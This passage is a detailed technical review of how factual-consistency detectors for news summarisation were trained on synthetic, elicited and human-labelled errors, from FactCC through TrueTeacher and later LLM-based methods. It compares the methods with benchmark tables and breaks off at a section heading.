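In 2019 most summarisers copied or lightly reworded single sentences, and many of their errors were simple. One summary of a CNN story gave a quadriplegic man the name of his mother, Nyia Parler, whom police had taken into custody. Another dated the video game *Space Invaders* to 1970 instead of the late 1970s. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues at the software company Salesforce studied such outputs in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) and concluded that wrong names, numbers and pronouns were the most common errors. A program can easily make errors like these, so the team wrote rules that produced a million training examples. They trained a detector, FactCC, on these examples and tested it on real errors made by summarisers.

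### One sentence through every rule

The procedure needs articles but no summaries. A program picks a random sentence from an article and treats it as a one-sentence summary, or "claim". The unchanged sentence is faithful because it is copied from the article. Google's translation service then translates it into French, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian and back into English, and this paraphrase also counts as faithful.

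Other rules make a single change that should turn a faithful claim into an unfaithful one:

- An entity swap replaces a person, place or institution with another name from the same article.
- A number swap does the same with dates and other numbers.
- A pronoun swap replaces one pronoun with another of the same grammatical form, such as "his" with "your".
- Negation adds "not" after an auxiliary verb, or removes a "not" that is already there.

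The program applies the rules to both the original sentence and its paraphrase, so one source sentence can yield several unfaithful claims. It also adds noise by duplicating or deleting words at random, without changing the label. The noise is meant to stop the detector from treating repeated words, which were common in generated text at the time, as factual errors.

In a later test of FactCC's method, Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, illustrate the rules with a sentence about Apple. Written out in full, the steps give:

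| Step | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Apple has been accused of misleading customers over its new iPad 3.0 version. | faithful |
| Back-translation | Customers have accused Apple of misinformation over its new iPad 3.0 version. | faithful |
| Entity swap | Apple has been accused of misleading customers over its new **iPhone** 3.0 version. | unfaithful |
| Number swap | Apple has been accused of misleading customers over its new iPad **10** version. | unfaithful |
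| Pronoun swap | Apple has been accused of misleading customers over **her** new iPad 3.0 version. | unfaithful |
| Negation | Apple has **not** been accused of misleading customers over its new iPad 3.0 version. | unfaithful |
| Noise | Apple has **has** been accused of misleading customers over its new iPad 3.0 version. | faithful |

The back-translated claim has the wrong label. In the original sentence, Apple misled the customers, but in the paraphrase the customers are the accusers. In the article, a consumer watchdog took Apple to court. A detector trained on this example learns to accept an intrinsic error.

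Another weakness is that many of the unfaithful claims look wrong even to someone who has not read the article. The entity rule keeps people, places and institutions in one pool, so one of Kryściński and colleagues' examples turns "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" into "Charlton coach Bordeaux". In another, a news report refers to "your estranged wife Mona Dotcom". A classifier could learn to flag such sentences without comparing them with the source.

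The full set contains 1,003,355 claims, of which 50.2% are unfaithful. Kryściński and colleagues used it to fine-tune the 110-million-parameter version of BERT, a pretrained language model from Google. The model receives the whole article and one claim, and outputs "consistent" or "inconsistent". A second version, FactCCX, also highlights the passage that should support the claim and the words that seem wrong. It could learn this without human help because the program records where each claim came from and what it changed.

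### The test on 503 sentences

To get natural errors, Kryściński and colleagues hand-labelled sentences from ten summarisers trained on CNN/DailyMail, 931 for validation and 503 for the final test. They had tried crowd workers first, but the workers disagreed too often. In a later experiment, agreement among crowd workers was 0.16 without FactCCX's highlights and still only 0.25 with them, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

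As baselines, the team trained the same BERT model on two existing datasets with human-written examples. MNLI contains sentence pairs labelled for entailment, and FEVER contains claims to check against Wikipedia.

| Training data | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (entailment) | 51.51% | 0.09 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 52.07% | 0.09 |
| FactCC's synthetic errors | 74.15% | 0.51 |

Measured by balanced accuracy, FactCC was far better than guessing, while the entailment baseline was barely better. *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summaries Using Entity Retrieval* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) reports that 62 of the 503 sentences (12%) were unfaithful. Together with FactCC's balanced accuracy and F1, this implies that it caught 36 errors, missed 26 and raised 43 false alarms. Its recall was 58%, and more than half of its alarms were wrong. The entailment baseline caught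 only about three errors.

Neither F1 nor balanced accuracy is enough alone, because F1 depends on the share of sentences that are unfaithful and balanced accuracy is unaffected by it. FactCC's F1 would rise to 0.69 if half the sentences were unfaithful. Plain accuracy would be worse than either, because a program that passed every sentence would score 88% without catching any errors, while FactCC scored 86%.

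Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2020) published the conference version a year later, with balanced accuracy of 72.65% for FactCC and 51.39% for the entailment baseline. These scores changed slightly, probably because the team fixed some misaligned examples and recomputed the results, as they note on their code page. F1 is now 0.86 for both models. These values match the share of correct verdicts, so the team seems to have computed F1 differently this time. Anyone who compared only the new F1 scores would conclude that the synthetic training had made no difference.

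Kryściński and colleagues also used natural errors to choose which version of the model to test. They saved several versions during training and picked the one that did best on the 931 hand-labelled validation sentences. A developer with no labelled summaries could not choose a version this way.

Some of the errors FactCC caught resemble its training data. One summary said that Angela Moore, a publicist, was "back home resting and enjoying time with his grandchildren", but the person resting was the blues guitarist B.B. King. An entity swap creates the same kind of error by replacing one name with another. Most of the examples that FactCC misclassified involved violations of common sense, which are easy for people to spot but hard to write as rules. It also had trouble with the order of events, references between sentences, and claims whose support was spread across distant parts of the article.

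Lee and colleagues found an even wider gap when they tried to correct errors rather than detect them. They trained two kinds of model on summaries in which a program had swapped one name for another of the same type. On 3,000 new summaries, half altered in the same way and half left unaltered, the models gave the right result 91% to 92% of the time. They repaired only 6 to 9 of FactCC's 62 natural errors. One summary placed an event "on Raymond", a word from a sitcom's title, instead of on a front porch, as in the article. Lee and colleagues' corrector flagged "Raymond" but couldn't replace it with "front porch" because it could only choose from the article's named entities.

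### A weak baseline

The synthetic errors contributed less than FactCC's 23-point lead over the entailment baseline suggests. Kryściński and colleagues also ran a ranking test, in which the models received a source sentence with one faithful and one unfaithful claim and had to score the faithful one higher. FactCC got 30.0% of the pairs wrong and the entailment baseline 32.1%, a difference of about two points.

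Unlike the main test, the ranking test needs no threshold and presents a single source sentence instead of a whole article. Both differences help an entailment model. Laban and colleagues later tested similar changes on the 503 sentences in FactCC's test set, using a somewhat stronger entailment model that had not been trained on planted errors. With a threshold tuned on labelled data, it scored 61.3% when it read whole articles and 83.8% when it compared sentence with sentence. FactCC's classifier, which had been trained on a million planted errors, scored 75.9%, also with a tuned threshold.

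FactCC scored lower, at 60% to 63%, when Laban and colleagues ran it on three other sets of labelled CNN/DailyMail summaries. Because these summaries also come from CNN/DailyMail, a change of news source or summarisation dataset can't explain the drop. The labels may explain it, since the other sets have one verdict per summary rather than per sentence. Another possible reason is that Kryściński and colleagues picked their model using summaries from the same ten summarisers as their own test data. Across all six datasets in the benchmark, FactCC's classifier averaged 62.8% and whole-document entailment averaged 61.3%.

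The synthetic data was useful in a smaller role. When Laban and colleagues used 10,000 of FactCC's examples to train the 50 weights that combine their entailment scores, balanced accuracy rose from 83.8% to 89.5% on the 503 sentences and from 72.1% to 74.4% across the benchmark. Part of this gain may come from using every score instead of only the highest. But the weights are also unlikely to pick up on odd wording such as "Charlton coach Bordeaux", because there are only 50 of them and their inputs are scores, not words.

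### Letting a model write the errors

If errors made by rules look artificial, a language model might produce better ones. In *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, Goyal and Durrett (2020) used a paraphrasing model to write ten versions of a sentence, ranked from most to least probable. They assumed that the lowest-ranked were the most likely to contain errors. They did not instruct the model to make errors, so these are closer to elicited errors than to FactCC's swaps, although Goyal and Durrett classify both as synthetic data.

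The same paper introduced a detector that checks each grammatical link in a sentence, so it can show which part of the sentence is wrong. These links, called arcs, come from a dependency parser, a program that connects each word to the word it depends on grammatically. In the false summary sentence "Unions expect the tower to reopen on Thursday", one arc connects "expect" to its subject, "Unions", and another connects "reopen" to "Thursday". The Eiffel Tower item supports the second arc but not the first, because the operator expected the reopening. The detector encodes the source and the sentence together, then uses the representations of the two words in each arc to output the probability that the source supports the relation between them.

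Labelling arcs by hand would be slow, so Goyal and Durrett labelled them automatically. An arc in a low-ranked paraphrase counts as supported if it also occurs in the original sentence or in a correct paraphrase. If the only other place it occurs is the model's top-ranked paraphrase, it stays unlabelled, because that paraphrase may well be correct. Every other arc counts as unsupported. On 100 sentence pairs, these labels matched manual labels 82% of the time.

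Goyal and Durrett then compared this data with a set made by swapping words at random. The experiment used paraphrases of single sentences, not summaries. A detector trained on swaps classified 98.5% of arcs correctly on new swaps but only 71.6% on the paraphrasing model's output, where calling every arc supported would have scored about 73%. In sentences where a correct synonym had replaced a word, it labeled fewer than 30% of the arcs as supported, although all of them were. Transfer worked better in the other direction. A detector trained on the paraphrasing model's output scored 88.4% on new output of the same kind and 90.2% on swaps.

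### Six detectors on natural errors

Goyal and Durrett's 2021 study moved the comparison to summaries and tested the result on natural errors. It used two synthetic training sets for each of two news datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. The "entity-centric" set follows FactCC's rules and has about 50,000 examples. The "generation-centric" set has 40,000 and takes its errors from the tenth-best paraphrase of each reference summary.

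They trained three detectors on each set, all starting from the same pretrained model, ELECTRA. The sentence-level detector works like FactCC and gives one verdict for the whole summary. The arc-level detector rejects a summary if it finds any arc unsupported. A weakly supervised version of the arc detector learns from summary labels alone. It relies on two constraints: every arc in a faithful summary must have support, and an unfaithful summary must contain at least one unsupported arc that does not occur in the source. The training objective, which the detector maximises, is

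L = log ∏ P(arc *a* is supported), over all arcs that must have support
  + log [1 − ∏ P(arc *a* is supported)], over the remaining arcs of an unfaithful summary

The second term is the log-probability that at least one of the remaining arcs is unsupported. If an unfaithful summary has two such arcs and the detector gives them a 0.9 and a 0.2 probability of support, the term is log(1 − 0.9 × 0.2) = log 0.82. The label does not identify which arc is wrong, so the detector has to learn this from many examples.

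Goyal and Durrett took their natural errors from FactCC's 503 sentences and 500 of the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues had labelled. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

| Source of training errors | Detector | CNN/DailyMail, synthetic | CNN/DailyMail, natural | XSum, synthetic | XSum, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC's rules | Sentence | 96.4 | 72.3 | 96.1 | 50.9 |
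| FactCC's rules | Arc | 95.4 | 76.7 | 94.3 | 51.2 |
| FactCC's rules | Arc, weakly supervised | 94.8 | 75.2 | 95.3 | 53.6 |
| Paraphrasing model | Sentence | 91.2 | 64.4 | 97.9 | 54.2 |
| Paraphrasing model | Arc | 97.3 | 72.1 | 97.1 | 53.0 |
| Paraphrasing model | Arc, weakly supervised | 97.8 | 71.1 | 95.9 | 51.6 |

Every detector scored above 90% on new synthetic errors of the kind it was trained on. Scores fell to 64–77% on natural errors in CNN/DailyMail summaries, and to 51–54% on natural errors in XSum summaries, which is close to guessing.

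Scores on synthetic errors also did not reliably predict scores on natural ones. Of the three CNN/DailyMail detectors trained on errors made by FactCC's rules, the sentence-level one did best on synthetic errors and worst on natural errors, although the differences are small. Goyal and Durrett also found that performance on synthetic errors rose steadily during training while performance on natural errors went up and down, so a developer could not use the synthetic score alone to decide when to stop training.

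On CNN/DailyMail, all three detectors did four to eight points better when trained on errors from FactCC's rules than on the paraphrasing model's errors, even though the latter had looked promising in the earlier experiment. The paraphrasing model's mistakes may have been no closer to a summariser's because it rewords one short text and has no long article in which to confuse two people or two events.

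### Why XSum was harder

To find the cause, Goyal and Durrett sorted errors by hand into four groups. Entity errors are wrong names, quantities or dates. Event errors are false claims about what happened or who did it. Noun phrase errors attach a wrong description to something. The fourth group contains the remaining errors, such as garbled or repeated text. They divided each of the first three groups into intrinsic and extrinsic errors, a distinction that is less direct in FRANK's error types.

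The article behind the Apple example quotes a lawyer, Paul Anastassiou, and mentions a network operator, Telstra. A summary that refers to "Paul Telstra" contains an intrinsic entity error. A summary that adds that somebody held a press conference contains an extrinsic event error. The lawyer said Apple had never claimed the iPad would work fully on Telstra's network, so a summary saying the lawyer "never claimed" this contains an intrinsic event error.

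Goyal and Durrett labelled 100 XSum summaries by BART, which was then one of the best summarisers. They also labelled 50 CNN/DailyMail summaries by ten older models and samples of both synthetic sets. In the XSum summaries, 60% of the errors were extrinsic, probably because XSum's reference summaries contain many unsupported facts. FactCC's rules take replacement names and numbers from the article, so the errors they produce are mostly swaps and almost never add new information.

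FactCC's synthetic errors did not fully match the real ones on CNN/DailyMail either. Most of the real errors were intrinsic event errors, which arose when a model shortened a sentence or merged two. One summary said two boys from Delaware were "in critical condition at the U.S. Virgin Islands", but they were in hospital after a trip there. FactCC's rules created event errors almost only by swapping pronouns.

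The 60% figure depends on who labelled the errors. On 50 summaries that both researchers annotated, they agreed on which words were wrong 74% of the time. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) compared the labels with another project's labels for BART's XSum summaries. Goyal and Durrett had marked more intrinsic and fewer extrinsic errors than the other annotators. Pooling several datasets, Tang and colleagues put the extrinsic share at about 70% for XSum and 50% for CNN/DailyMail. The XSum finding is therefore well supported. The contrast with CNN/DailyMail is less certain, partly because the pooling counted all of FRANK's entity errors in these summaries as extrinsic, and Tang and colleagues found that some were not.

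Missing extrinsic errors may not be the whole explanation, since detectors can also fail by rejecting faithful summaries. FactCC's faithful examples are copied sentences and their back-translations, whereas a faithful XSum summary often condenses several parts of an article into one new sentence. In the 2020 version of their paper, Kryściński and colleagues tested FactCC on XSum, where it scored 54.11%. The entailment baseline, which FactCC had easily beaten on CNN/DailyMail, scored 59.92%. They blamed FactCC's low score on the lack of paraphrases that span several sentences.

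Their other score for that test, an F1 of 0.73 for FactCC on XSum, supports the same conclusion. If this F1 is again simply the share of correct verdicts, and if about 10% of the summaries were faithful, as in Laban and colleagues' version of the data, then FactCC flagged roughly 78% of the unfaithful summaries and 70% of the faithful ones. Its problem would then be that it flagged most summaries, faithful or not, rather than that it overlooked extrinsic errors. If so, better synthetic errors would not have been enough, and the training set would also have needed more realistic faithful summaries.

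### What 2,000 human labels achieved

Goyal and Durrett also trained detectors on 2,000 more labelled XSum summaries from Maynez and colleagues' data, in place of the synthetic sets. On the same 500 test summaries, the sentence-level detector scored 65.6%, the weakly supervised arc detector 70.9% and the full arc detector 78.7%. None of the detectors trained on 40,000 or more synthetic examples had scored above 55%.

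The difference between 65.6% and 78.7% arises because only the full arc detector could learn from the annotators' marks on the exact words that lacked support. A label for a whole summary doesn't identify those words, and they are hard to infer from only 2,000 examples. Synthetic errors always come with their location, an advantage that human labels lack when they apply only to the whole summary.

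Goyal and Durrett used the resulting detector to find unsupported words in XSum's reference summaries, then trained BART to ignore those words. Seven annotators judged summaries of 50 articles, and the average share of "factual" verdicts rose from 37.4% to 46.5%.

On CNN/DailyMail, however, the best detector trained on XSum's human labels scored only 55.9%, while a detector trained on FactCC's rule-generated errors scored 76.7% on the same test. Natural training data can therefore fail to transfer too. In this case, how closely the training errors resembled those in the test mattered more than whether they were natural or synthetic.

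Part of this failure may come from the threshold. Tang and colleagues tested the arc detector, trained on XSum labels, on a larger collection of CNN/DailyMail summaries, choosing thresholds on labelled examples from that collection. It scored 69.7% on summaries by the oldest models and 59.4% on those by the newest. They also found that every detector they tested needed a higher threshold on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum. CNN/DailyMail summaries stay close to the article's wording, so faithful ones get high scores and even a slightly lower score can indicate an error. A detector that keeps its XSum threshold will miss many of these errors.

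Within XSum, human labels seemed to transfer well from one summariser to another. Goyal and Durrett trained the arc detector on summaries from every source except the model under test, and it scored 74% to 85%, about the same as when they included 200 summaries by that model. But Maynez and colleagues' data has five summaries of each article, so the 2,000 training summaries from the other sources covered every article in the test. The experiment shows transfer to a new summariser only on articles the detector had seen in training.

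### Results from an earlier generation of summarisers

The ten models that wrote the summaries in FactCC's test set date from 2017 and 2018, before the best summarisers used large pretrained models. To see how much the summariser's age matters, Tang and colleagues combined nine labelled datasets and split the summaries into those by models from before the Transformer (the neural network design behind today's language models), those by early Transformers, and those by later fine-tuned models such as BART.

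On CNN/DailyMail, balanced accuracy fell by about ten points on average from the oldest group of models to the newest. The trained version of SummaC dropped from 78.9% to 70.3%, and QAFactEval, a question-answering detector, dropped from 80.3% to 61.6%. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the older models making more obvious errors, such as repetition. About 70% of the CNN/DailyMail test summaries came from the oldest group, so an average over the whole set mostly measured how well detectors caught errors that newer models no longer made. On XSum, accuracy showed no consistent trend.

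FactCC's 74% belongs to that oldest group. Its rules were based on the errors that one generation of summarisers made on one news dataset, and a detector trained with them caught over half of those errors. We can't infer from this how well a detector trained with the same rules would catch LLM errors, such as calling someone's partner "their daughter".

*Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) cites Goyal and Durrett's study as a reason to abandon synthetic errors, and instead has GPT-4o mark unsupported passages in summaries that LLMs wrote normally. *TrueBrief* (2026) still uses entity swaps, but to train summarisers rather than detectors. After swapping the names, it has an LLM paraphrase some or all of the sentences and add unsupported details, so that the bad summaries contain both intrinsic and extrinsic errors.

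## MFMA and Falsesum: errors written by trained text generators

In 2022, MFMA and Falsesum each trained a text generator to write synthetic errors, aiming for more natural errors than FactCC's swaps. Both assumed that the human-written reference summaries in CNN/DailyMail were faithful, and had the generator rewrite parts of each one.

### MFMA: guessing hidden words

*Masked Summarization to Generate Factually Inconsistent Summaries for Improved Factual Consistency Checking* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2022) presents MFMA, short for "mask-and-fill with masked article", a method for generating unfaithful summaries. MFMA hides some of the names and noun phrases in an article and its reference summary, then trains BART to restore the summary from the two masked texts. The team trained BART on half of the CNN/DailyMail training set and ran it on the other half. BART often fills the gaps incorrectly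 because so much information is missing, and MFMA labels every summary BART restores as unfaithful.

One article profiles Guus Hiddink, a football manager who was coaching both Russia and Chelsea. In the reference summary, he is "in charge of Chelsea until end of the season". When BART filled gaps in that summary without the article, it called Hiddink "President of Russia", an error few readers would miss. When it was given the article with some text removed, it kept him as a football manager but put him "in charge of the country until the end of the season", a mistake a summariser could plausibly make.

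MFMA's results depend on how much of the text it hides. When Lee and colleagues hid 40% of the names and noun phrases in an article about Tropical Storm Andrea, BART returned the reference summary almost word for word, with "Andrea" misspelt. MFMA would have labelled this essentially faithful summary as unfaithful. At 80%, BART doubled the storm's speed and predicted a "significant increase in strength" where the forecast was for little change. At 100%, it produced vague filler such as "The center of the storm forms." The best detector came from hiding 60% of these phrases in the article and 80% in the summary.

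Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on MFMA's errors and on FactCC's. Average balanced accuracy on four sets of natural CNN/DailyMail summaries was 73.9% with MFMA and 68.2% with FactCC. On three sets of XSum summaries, MFMA did no better than FactCC (60.9% against 61.2%). They also tried hiding whole sentences, which could in principle produce larger errors, but the resulting detector scored only 53.5% on CNN/DailyMail.

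### Falsesum: choosing from the wrong phrases

The generator in *Falsesum* (Utama, Bambrick and colleagues, 2022) gets phrases to choose from. A program extracts verbs, and the people or things attached to them, from the article and the reference summary and shuffles them into two lists. It then blanks out some phrases in the summary and adds the code word "intrinsic" or "extrinsic".

For intrinsic errors, the lists include the correct phrases during training, and the generator learns to put them back. To write errors, the program then removes the correct phrases, so the generator must use others from the article. For extrinsic errors, the lists omit the correct phrases during training too, so the generator learns to invent something plausible.

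One reference summary reads "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges." The program removes the judges and their plea from the lists and keeps only "federal fraud charges". The lists still contain "many children" and "face", and the generator writes "Many of the children face federal fraud charges." In an extrinsic example, the generator writes that an alliance is "planning to impose limits on emissions", when it was pressing for action at a climate conference.

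Utama and colleagues tested how natural the errors look by training classifiers to tell altered summaries from unaltered ones without the article. The best classifier was right 69% of the time on Falsesum's data and 82% on FactCC's, compared with about 50% for guessing. Falsesum's errors are therefore harder to spot from the wording alone, though some are still absurd, such as a summary in which the footballer Luis Suarez "took three minutes to ignite symbolism". The labels are also noisy, since a manual check of 200 altered summaries found that only 86% of the intended intrinsic errors and 81% of the intended extrinsic ones made the summary unfaithful.

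Utama and colleagues then added 100,000 examples from each method to the training data of an entailment model. Across four test sets, the model averaged 74.2% with Falsesum's examples and 69.0% with FactCC's. Falsesum's biggest lead was on FactCC's own hand-labelled summaries (83.5% against 73.9%).

This advantage disappeared on newer summaries. *AMRFact* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) retrained Falsesum and FactCC from the same, larger entailment model and tested them on summaries by later fine-tuned models such as BART. Falsesum scored 52.6% and FactCC 57.4%. Bad training examples were part of the problem. *AMRFact* filtered out altered summaries that still followed from the original, along with those that strayed too far from the article. This cut FactCC's million examples to about 81,000 but raised its score to 65.8%. Falsesum's score rose only to 56.0%.

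### Errors that come from cutting and joining

To find which natural errors detectors still missed, Luo, Fan and colleagues ran MFMA and the trained version of SummaC on FRANK's test set in *On the Intractability to Synthesize Factual Inconsistencies in Summarization*. The table shows the percentage of unfaithful summaries that each detector passed as faithful, by error type. The last column shows FactFT, the detector the team built in response.

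| Error type | MFMA | SummaC | FactFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference | 67.9 | 67.9 | 51.9 |
| Discourse link | 66.7 | 57.1 | 47.6 |
| Grammatical | 30.6 | 31.6 | 23.5 |
| Relation | 21.9 | 18.1 | 6.7 |
| Entity | 20.6 | 23.4 | 7.8 |
| Circumstance | 20.0 | 15.5 | 10.9 |
| Out of article | 9.6 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Other | 87.5 | 75.0 | 62.5 |

MFMA missed about two-thirds of coreference and discourse link errors, but less than 32% of the errors of each other named type. Luo and colleagues argue that methods that alter individual words or phrases rarely create coreference or discourse link errors.

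In one of their examples, the source reports catches of goldfish weighing up to 2kg, and of koi carp weighing up to 8kg and measuring a metre. The summary reads "Goldfish are being caught weighing up to 8kg and one metre in length." FactCC's number swap could change the goldfish's weight to 8kg, but it would leave the koi carp and their length in the sentence. The natural error comes from deleting the words between the goldfish and the carp's measurements. If FactCC's random noise made this deletion in a faithful claim, the result would keep its "faithful" label in the training data.

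In another example, Mr Katter said the Government believed that Mr Gordon would quit after an accusation of domestic violence. The summary reads, "Mr Katter said he would quit after he was accused of domestic violence." The summary omits Mr Gordon's name, so "he" refers to Mr Katter. Swapping "he" for another pronoun would produce a different and more obvious error.

MFMA could produce the goldfish sentence with a single substitution if a reference summary described only the koi carp. It could mask "koi carp", and BART could fill the gap with "goldfish". But this depends on having such a summary and on BART happening to produce that word, whereas a summariser that shortens sentences makes such mistakes routinely.

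A lack of training examples may not be the main reason detectors miss these errors. SummaC missed the same share of coreference errors as MFMA, although its entailment model was trained on sentence pairs written by people. FactFT was trained on natural errors, including some from FRANK, and still missed about half of the errors of both types. Copying may be another reason, since both example summaries consist almost entirely of words from the source. When Utama and colleagues tested a FactCC-trained model on the summaries with the most copied text, it classified nearly all of them as consistent and scored about 50%.

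The figures for link errors may also come from very few summaries. The three percentages are consistent with 14, 12 and 10 missed errors in a sample of 21. If so, the 95% confidence interval for MFMA's 66.7% would be roughly 45% to 83%.

### FactFT: a few thousand human labels

Luo and colleagues concluded that natural summaries with human labels were a better source of training data. They trained a 900-million-parameter entailment model on 2,857 such summaries from the validation sets in Laban and colleagues' benchmark, adjusting only 0.14% of its parameters to limit overfitting. They tested the resulting model, FactFT, on the benchmark's six test sets. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent. The last two columns show the same entailment model trained either on FactCC's synthetic errors or on natural summaries from datasets other than the one being tested.

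| Test set | FactCC | MFMA | FactFT | Same model, FactCC's errors | Same model, tested dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | 63.1 | 64.6 | 82.3 | 78.0 | 77.4 |
| FactCC | 75.9 | 84.5 | 91.0 | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| FRANK | 59.4 | 81.3 | 87.1 | 78.2 | 86.8 |
| SummEval | 60.1 | 75.5 | 85.7 | 74.2 | 85.6 |
| Polytope | 61.0 | 58.0 | 51.0 | 60.9 | 57.9 |
| XSumFaith | 57.6 | 53.6 | 57.7 | 66.0 | 63.1 |
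| Average | 62.9 | 69.6 | 75.8 | 74.4 | 76.7 |

FactFT's average of 75.8% is well above MFMA's 69.6% and FactCC's 62.9%, but most of its lead over FactCC comes from its stronger entailment model. Training that model on FactCC's errors instead cut the gap from 12.9 points to 1.4. Training on natural summaries still gave much better results on FRANK and SummEval, using a few thousand examples instead of a million, but synthetic errors did better on Polytope and XSumFaith. Luo and colleagues did not train the same model on MFMA's errors, so the cause of FactFT's lead over MFMA is unclear.

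FactFT also had the advantage of training on summaries from the same collections as its test data. The team removed every training summary whose article appeared in a test set, so the detector could not have memorised the test articles. It could still have learned the habits of particular summarisers, or how strict a group of annotators was. To check this, the team left the tested dataset out of training, and the average score rose slightly. However, the team seems to have used labelled summaries from the left-out dataset to choose which version of the detector to keep. Most of the remaining training data also came from CNN/DailyMail, as did most of the test data. The check suggests that FactFT did not depend on one dataset's labels, but it doesn't show how FactFT would do on other kinds of document or on summaries by LLMs.

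FactFT scored 51.0% on Polytope, about the same as guessing, and 57.7% on XSumFaith. Its training data included only about 15 faithful summaries from these two datasets, and it learned to reject nearly every summary that resembled theirs. Part of the problem is the threshold, since FactFT ranked Polytope's summaries better than MFMA did (ROC-AUC of 66.8% versus 59.9%) even though it classified them worse. Polytope also counts mere omissions as errors.

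### TrueTeacher: natural summaries with an LLM's labels

Hand-labelling is slow, so Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023), in *TrueTeacher*, had an LLM label natural summaries. They trained five versions of Google's T5 model, from very small to 11 billion parameters, to write summaries, and ran each version on CNN/DailyMail articles. FLAN-PaLM, a Google LLM with 540 billion parameters, then labelled each summary as faithful or unfaithful, producing 1.4 million labelled examples.

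Gekhman and colleagues call this data synthetic because a model wrote the labels, but the errors are natural. One article describes a fire engine that sank into a sinkhole in a flooded part of Los Angeles. In a T5 summary, a firefighter rescues a truck that sank, "causing extensive flooding". This reverses cause and effect, a kind of link error that Luo and colleagues found hard to synthesise. Most of the errors came from weak summarisers. FLAN-PaLM labelled 68% of the smallest model's summaries inconsistent, compared with 14% of the largest's.

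Experts checked 100 of the labels and agreed with 89. Of the 50 summaries that FLAN-PaLM had labelled faithful, 10 contained an error, while only one of the 50 it had labelled unfaithful was actually faithful. A detector trained on these labels therefore learns to accept some of the errors that FLAN-PaLM misses.

Even so, a detector trained partly on TrueTeacher's data did better than FLAN-PaLM, the LLM that labelled that data. An 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained on ANLI, a set of human-written entailment examples, had an average ROC-AUC of 82.7% on five sets of natural summaries. Adding TrueTeacher's data raised this to 87.8%, compared with 84.9% for FLAN-PaLM.

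Gekhman and colleagues also compared TrueTeacher with earlier methods by training the same T5 model on 100,000 examples from each. The table gives ROC-AUC in per cent. The baseline's score differs slightly from 82.7% because they retrained the baseline.

| Data added to ANLI | CNN/DailyMail summaries | XSum summaries | All five test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 85.0 | 82.0 |
| FactCC | 84.2 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
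| Falsesum | 87.8 | 75.4 | 80.8 |
| TrueTeacher | 87.9 | 86.0 | 86.4 |

On CNN/DailyMail, the source of all the training articles, Falsesum's planted errors were as useful as TrueTeacher's natural ones. On XSum, Falsesum lowered the score by almost ten points, while TrueTeacher raised it by one. Gekhman and colleagues take this as evidence that natural summaries make a detector more robust to new kinds of document. But the comparison on XSum is uneven. Their T5 summarisers were trained on XSum, so TrueTeacher's training data, unlike Falsesum's, already contained summaries in XSum's style.

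A further experiment separated the effect of natural summaries from that of better labels. Relabelling Falsesum's summaries with FLAN-PaLM raised the detector's overall score from 80.8% to 85.3%. Training on TrueTeacher's natural summaries, with enough labels flipped to make them as unreliable as Falsesum's, gave 85.5%, and training on the same summaries with good labels gave 86.4%. So with accurate labels, the detector scored about one point lower when trained on planted errors than on natural ones, though the gap was three points for a much smaller T5 model.

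### Whether "intractable" still holds

Luo and colleagues expected that researchers could keep adding rules or LLM prompts to synthesise the errors a detector missed, such as coreference and link errors, but thought this would take too much repeated manual work because natural errors are so varied.

Qiu and colleagues showed that at least some link errors are easy to produce. Their method, AMRFact, converts a reference summary into a graph of its meaning, changes the graph, and turns it back into text. For example, changing "after" to "before" produces a summary in which the tennis player Martina Hingis begins a ban before failing the drug test that led to it. GPT-4 classified only 5 of 1,000 Falsesum summaries as containing a link error. Link errors made up 3.7% of AMRFact's training data, and removing them lowered balanced accuracy from 68.2% to 63.4%, a larger drop than from removing any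 other error type. However, AMRFact covers only time order and cause within single sentences, and leaves out coreference errors.

LLMs remove much of the remaining technical difficulty. A current model can write the goldfish sentence on request, or one that confuses two people from different paragraphs. Without further guidance, however, LLMs may write examples that are too simple. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FactCG*, found that a reader could verify 71% of the supported claims an LLM had written to train MiniCheck from a single link between two things in the source, compared with 43% of supported sentences in natural LLM summaries of news. When the team had GPT-4o write claims that combined three or four links, and added examples from multi-step question-answering datasets, their detector's balanced accuracy on a benchmark of natural errors rose by about three points to 77.2%. GPT-4o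 scored 75.9%. The benchmark includes question answering as well as summaries, and the scores are not broken down by error type, so they do not show whether the detector improved on coreference or link errors.

Detectors trained on LLM-written errors can also find human mistakes. In *HalluPeer*, the study of peer reviews, such a detector found all 20 natural errors, though with so few errors its true recall could be as low as 83%. It also flagged 22.1% of the reviews without errors, or about 250 false alarms.

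The harder task now is deciding which errors to request and in what proportions, because the natural mix varies from model to model. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector on TrueTeacher's summaries to get a realistic mix of errors, and on summaries that GPT-4 wrote with deliberate, subtle errors to cover types that the natural data might lack. The detector judges unfinished sentences so that it can steer a summariser away from errors while it writes. On natural LLM summaries cut off partway, its F1 was 0.48, compared with 0.28 for the same model before this training. Some of that gain must come from training on unfinished sentences, which the earlier version had not had.

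## Errors planted by people in summaries and code

The text generators behind MFMA and Falsesum sometimes produced nonsense, and sometimes produced faithful summaries that were then labeled unfaithful. A person who plants an error can read the source, keep the altered sentence plausible, and check that the source does not support it. But these errors take more work to produce than a program's swaps, and the errors people choose to plant differ from the mistakes models make.

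### One edit per summary

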